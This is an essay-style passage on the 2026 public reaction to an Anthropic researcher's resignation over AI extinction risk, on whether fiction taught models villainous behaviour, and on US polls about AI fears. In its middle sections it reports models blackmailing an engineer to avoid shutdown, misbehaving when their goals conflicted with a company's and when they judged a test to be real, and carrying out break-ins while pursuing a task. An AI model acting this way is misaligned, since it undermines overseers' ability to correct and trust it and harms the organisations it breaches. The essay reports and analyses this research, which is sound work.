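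On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces his first post, in which he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In follow-up posts he wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

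News coverage used Jacob Coxon's words, with headlines including Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. This time the alarming language came from the researchers, whereas in 2014 an editor had to add the robots to Stephen Hawking's warning to get a headline like that. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade.

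Most of the distortion came from what the headlines and opening sentences left out:

- Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". What worried him was a much more capable AI that could come from systems improving themselves. NDTV quoted this, under a headline that called Coxon's posts a "bombshell".
- Axios opened by writing that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had written that, but Hubinger's estimate ran to about 2036.
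- Further down, Axios told its readers that nobody was calling the threat imminent, and that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".
- Coxon had remedies in mind. He thought that American companies had become more likely to agree to slow down together, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that the posts left people anxious without telling them what to do. That is mostly true for the general public, but Coxon urged other researchers not to carry on just because "it's happening anyway".

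Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that machine learning researchers were already worried in 2022. When they were asked in a survey specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, their typical answer was a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, which is close to Hubinger's figure.

Coxon himself brought up the film when giving his warning, telling CBS that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator,' or from science fiction films". Researchers had spent years asking journalists not to make that comparison. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) carried the line "from the reach-for-the-Skynet dept." Seven months earlier, when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety team with a warning that the world was in peril, PC Gamer had called it "tempting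 to reach for the Skynet button" but thought his resignation letter hinted instead that Anthropic might be giving up its principles to compete.

*Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, an article on the Turkish news site Harici, points out that Coxon's deadline, the end of the decade, is close to 2029, when the machines fight humanity in *The Terminator*. The article acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect because the human resistance wins. In the film, Skynet is already about to lose the war in 2029.

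### "Hollywood saw it coming"

On 20 September the American public radio network NPR broadcast a discussion of killer AI in films. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026), in *Cineplexity*, headlined it with the claim that the AI apocalypse felt closer than ever and that Hollywood "saw it coming". According to the summary, the old films "feel more real than ever". Three years earlier, NPR's film critic had remarked that Hollywood had not thought of the things AI was actually doing.

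In April, Quanta Magazine had argued nearly the opposite, that stories in which AI develops a will to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people "say more about us than they do about language models".

How well Hollywood predicted what happened with AI depends on what counts as a prediction. *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *The Terminator* all showed people connecting a capable machine to important systems and then losing control of it, and the events of 2026 were a small example of this. But the films also predicted a nuclear war in 1997 and a talking, murderous ship's computer by 2001. None of the films involved a program that learns to write by reading the internet. With so many films about rogue machines, one or two were bound to resemble whatever went wrong first.

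Quanta's essay came out about three months before the first break-ins became public. The break-ins don't refute the essay, since a program can attack a company without any will to survive, and Anthropic's assessment attributed the attacks to the reckless pursuit of a task. Hugging Face still had to repair its systems. If the essay is right that people project motives onto language models, they may misjudge why a model does harm, but that wouldn't make the model harmless.

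### Whether models learn the villain's part from fiction

In May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the blackmail came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News (*Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). If so, films have affected AI systems directly, as well as the people who write about them.

A language model continues a text in a way that fits the text it was trained on, which is probably also why Bing's chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free. In the blackmail test, "Claude did what the stories said it would do" (The Next Web, 2026). The test's text contained an AI, a plan to shut it down, and an engineer with a guilty secret, and in thrillers that situation usually leads to blackmail.

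A chatbot that plays the villain in a conversation produces only words. The systems Coxon and Hubinger worry about can do more, as the computer scientist Cal Newport explains in a sceptical reply to them. Newport describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeats three steps:

1. It sends a language model a description of the goal and the situation so far, and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out whatever the model's answer describes.
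3. It records what happened and returns to the first step.

Newport points out that agents aren't necessarily dangerous and that millions of programmers use them every day. The training text could matter because, as he describes it, the program sends a threatening email if that is the most fitting next step in the story.

The phrase "internet text" covers much more than films, including plot summaries, forum arguments, essays warning about AI takeover, and news reports about Bing's "Sydney". The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is therefore narrower than the statement in Gulf News, though the article quotes a technical post in which Anthropic's researchers name science fiction stories as the most likely source. If the hypothesis is right, warnings about AI and reports about the blackmail test could also make models slightly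 worse.

Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis. The models that misbehaved came from different developers but were trained on much the same internet. However, Nick Bostrom's argument predicts the same result. He argues that a system would resist replacement because being replaced would stop it from reaching its goal.

Two findings from the 2025 tests are harder to explain as imitation of fiction. Models misbehaved in some scenarios that involved no threat of replacement, only a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. Stories about machines that want to survive don't explain that so easily, although there are also plenty of stories about disloyal employees. Claude also misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If it were only imitating a fictional villain, this should make little difference,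 but training may have taught it to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

Anthropic also tried to remove the behaviour. Its earlier post-training, the stage that follows initial training on internet text, had made the problem neither better nor worse. Showing the model examples of good behaviour was not enough. The company reported that teaching the model why the bad behaviour was wrong worked best.

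This is useful to know, but it tests how to stop the blackmail more than what caused it. Teaching a model ethics might stop it from blackmailing people whether it had picked up the idea from films or worked it out from its goal. To test the cause directly, researchers would train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about evil AI and compare how they behaved. Anthropic's "we believe" seems about the right strength, since the claim rests mainly on the test's resemblance to a familiar plot.

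### What pollsters asked

Pollsters ran many surveys on AI while these incidents were happening, especially in September 2026. Headline writers often presented the results together as though every pollster had asked the same question.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), written for Our World in Data, compares five American surveys and gives their wording and dates. Roser left out polls of people who had signed themselves up to a panel, because such samples can give badly wrong results. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent did.

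The table shows some of the surveys in Roser's comparison, along with others from that autumn. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own.

| Pollster and date | Adults surveyed | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 1–7 November 2021 | | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence computer programs in daily life makes you feel" | About two "more concerned than excited" for each one "more excited than concerned" |
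| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives | Harm 55%, good 34% |
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | As in 2021, but about "artificial intelligence (AI)" | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, middle answer 37% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 | How likely it is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least a "moderate" chance, about two thirds; "almost certain", 17% |
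| CNN and SSRS, 16–17 September 2026 | 1,206 | Whether the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence is more concerning or exciting | Concerned 88%, excited 12% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Quinnipiac, the same poll | | More harm or more good, as in March | Harm 53%, good 34% |
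| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | | How fast AI is developing | "Too fast" 64% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | "Extremely bad" 17%, "extremely good" 2% |

The September Quinnipiac figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AP-NORC result comes from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The Korean journalist 김 (2026) gives the CNN poll's sample and dates in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*.

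Much of the gap between CNN's 88 percent and Pew's 52 may come from the choice of answers. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. CNN's two answers add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for a middle one. Among the people in Pew's survey who took a side, 85 percent were more concerned than excited. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, a milder prospect than the AI surpassing human intelligence that CNN asked about.

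Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause in development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

### Concern and expectation

Quinnipiac's 73 percent was probably the most widely quoted of these figures. Roser takes it to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. That is a reasonable reading, but the figure doesn't measure how many people expect a catastrophe. The question was about future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred might well be somewhat concerned.

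Politico's question about likelihood comes closer to measuring expectation. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. But even this question asked what AI "could" do, and a person can be almost certain that something is possible without expecting it. The poll also did not measure terror, since a moderate chance of disaster might terrify one person and not another. The British *Scary Robots* survey can't provide an earlier figure for comparison because its statement about powerful computers did not mention destruction.

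Even in the month Coxon resigned, Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people misusing AI than about an AI takeover. Asked to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so.

In October 2026 Chapman University published its annual survey of American fears. The fear that AI would hurt the political process ranked third and the fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh, both ahead of the fear of a loved one falling seriously ill. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reported these results with a picture of a robot carrying guns, although the two fears were about politics and the economy. The ranking shows how widespread each fear is, not how strong, so it doesn't support the headline's claim that Americans feared AI more than a loved one getting cancer. One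 of Chapman's sociologists warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

### When opinion changed

Pew's question covers the longest period. In 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. Pew dropped a short definition of AI from the question in between, but it treats the results as one trend, and such a slight change in wording is unlikely to explain so large a shift.

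The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent by August 2023. In June 2026 it was 52 percent again. Most of the rise therefore came before the blackmail test, the break-ins and Coxon's resignation, and at the same time as the chatbots, the pause letter and the statement on extinction.

Quinnipiac polled before and after the break-ins and the resignation, and the answers about harm and good hardly changed. By contrast, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, based on a poll of 18–21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov draws on a panel that people sign up to, the kind Roser excluded, though this matters less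 when a pollster compares its own results over time. Both findings could be right, because someone who already expected AI to do more harm than good would give Quinnipiac the same answer even after coming to see the danger as more serious.

The incidents and warnings seem to have had a clearer effect on how important people thought AI was. In June 2025 AI still ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a public concern. In the CNN poll, 64 percent of registered voters called AI and data centres, the buildings that house AI companies' computers, very important to the coming congressional elections. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but agenda-setting would produce this pattern of more attention to AI and little change in people's overall opinion of it.

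### Incidents, warnings, jobs and films as causes

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 made a nearly identical complaint about safety and drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's post in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. The argument therefore can't be the main reason Coxon's posts drew so many more views.

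Lichtenberg suggests two causes. One is anger about data centres, which people blame for higher electricity bills. A majority of Americans turned against them in February and March 2026, so by September many were ready to hear something bad about the industry. The other is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people keep hearing a claim, find it more plausible as a result, and repeat it to others. Cascades can spread true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the danger.

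Two other differences probably mattered. Hubinger and a colleague, Samuel Marks, agreed with Coxon publicly while still working at Anthropic. Marks also cited the break-ins in support of the warning, which nobody could have done for Leike in 2024 because they hadn't happened yet.

The polls can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings. Politico, CNN and Quinnipiac published their results in the weeks after the resignation, when people had just heard about both. Distrust of the companies didn't lead most people to dismiss what their employees said. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in the Politico poll only 26 percent thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

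Money and jobs are a steadier source of worry. In the CNN poll, 48 percent expected AI to hurt their own finances and 18 percent expected it to help. Harici cites Stanford University research that found entry-level employment in the American industries most exposed to AI had fallen by nearly 20 percent. That gives people looking for a first job a reason to dislike AI, whether or not they fear a takeover. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* reports that three quarters of CNN's respondents felt more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited about AI's rapid growth, and their fears could easily include money and jobs.

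Films can't by themselves explain why opinion moved between 2021 and 2023, or why one resignation drew 100 times the audience of another. *The Terminator* was already 37 years old when Pew first asked its question in 2021, and it was as familiar then as in 2023. The film may have affected how people understood the news, but the polls did not measure that.

Opinion abroad fits the same pattern. Gallup surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and in 34 of them more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in many of those countries know the Terminator too, as the survey of France, India and Japan showed. Fear of the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse,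 Love It Anyway*). That fits Robert Lee's doubt in the 1960s that contact with computers would keep reassuring people.
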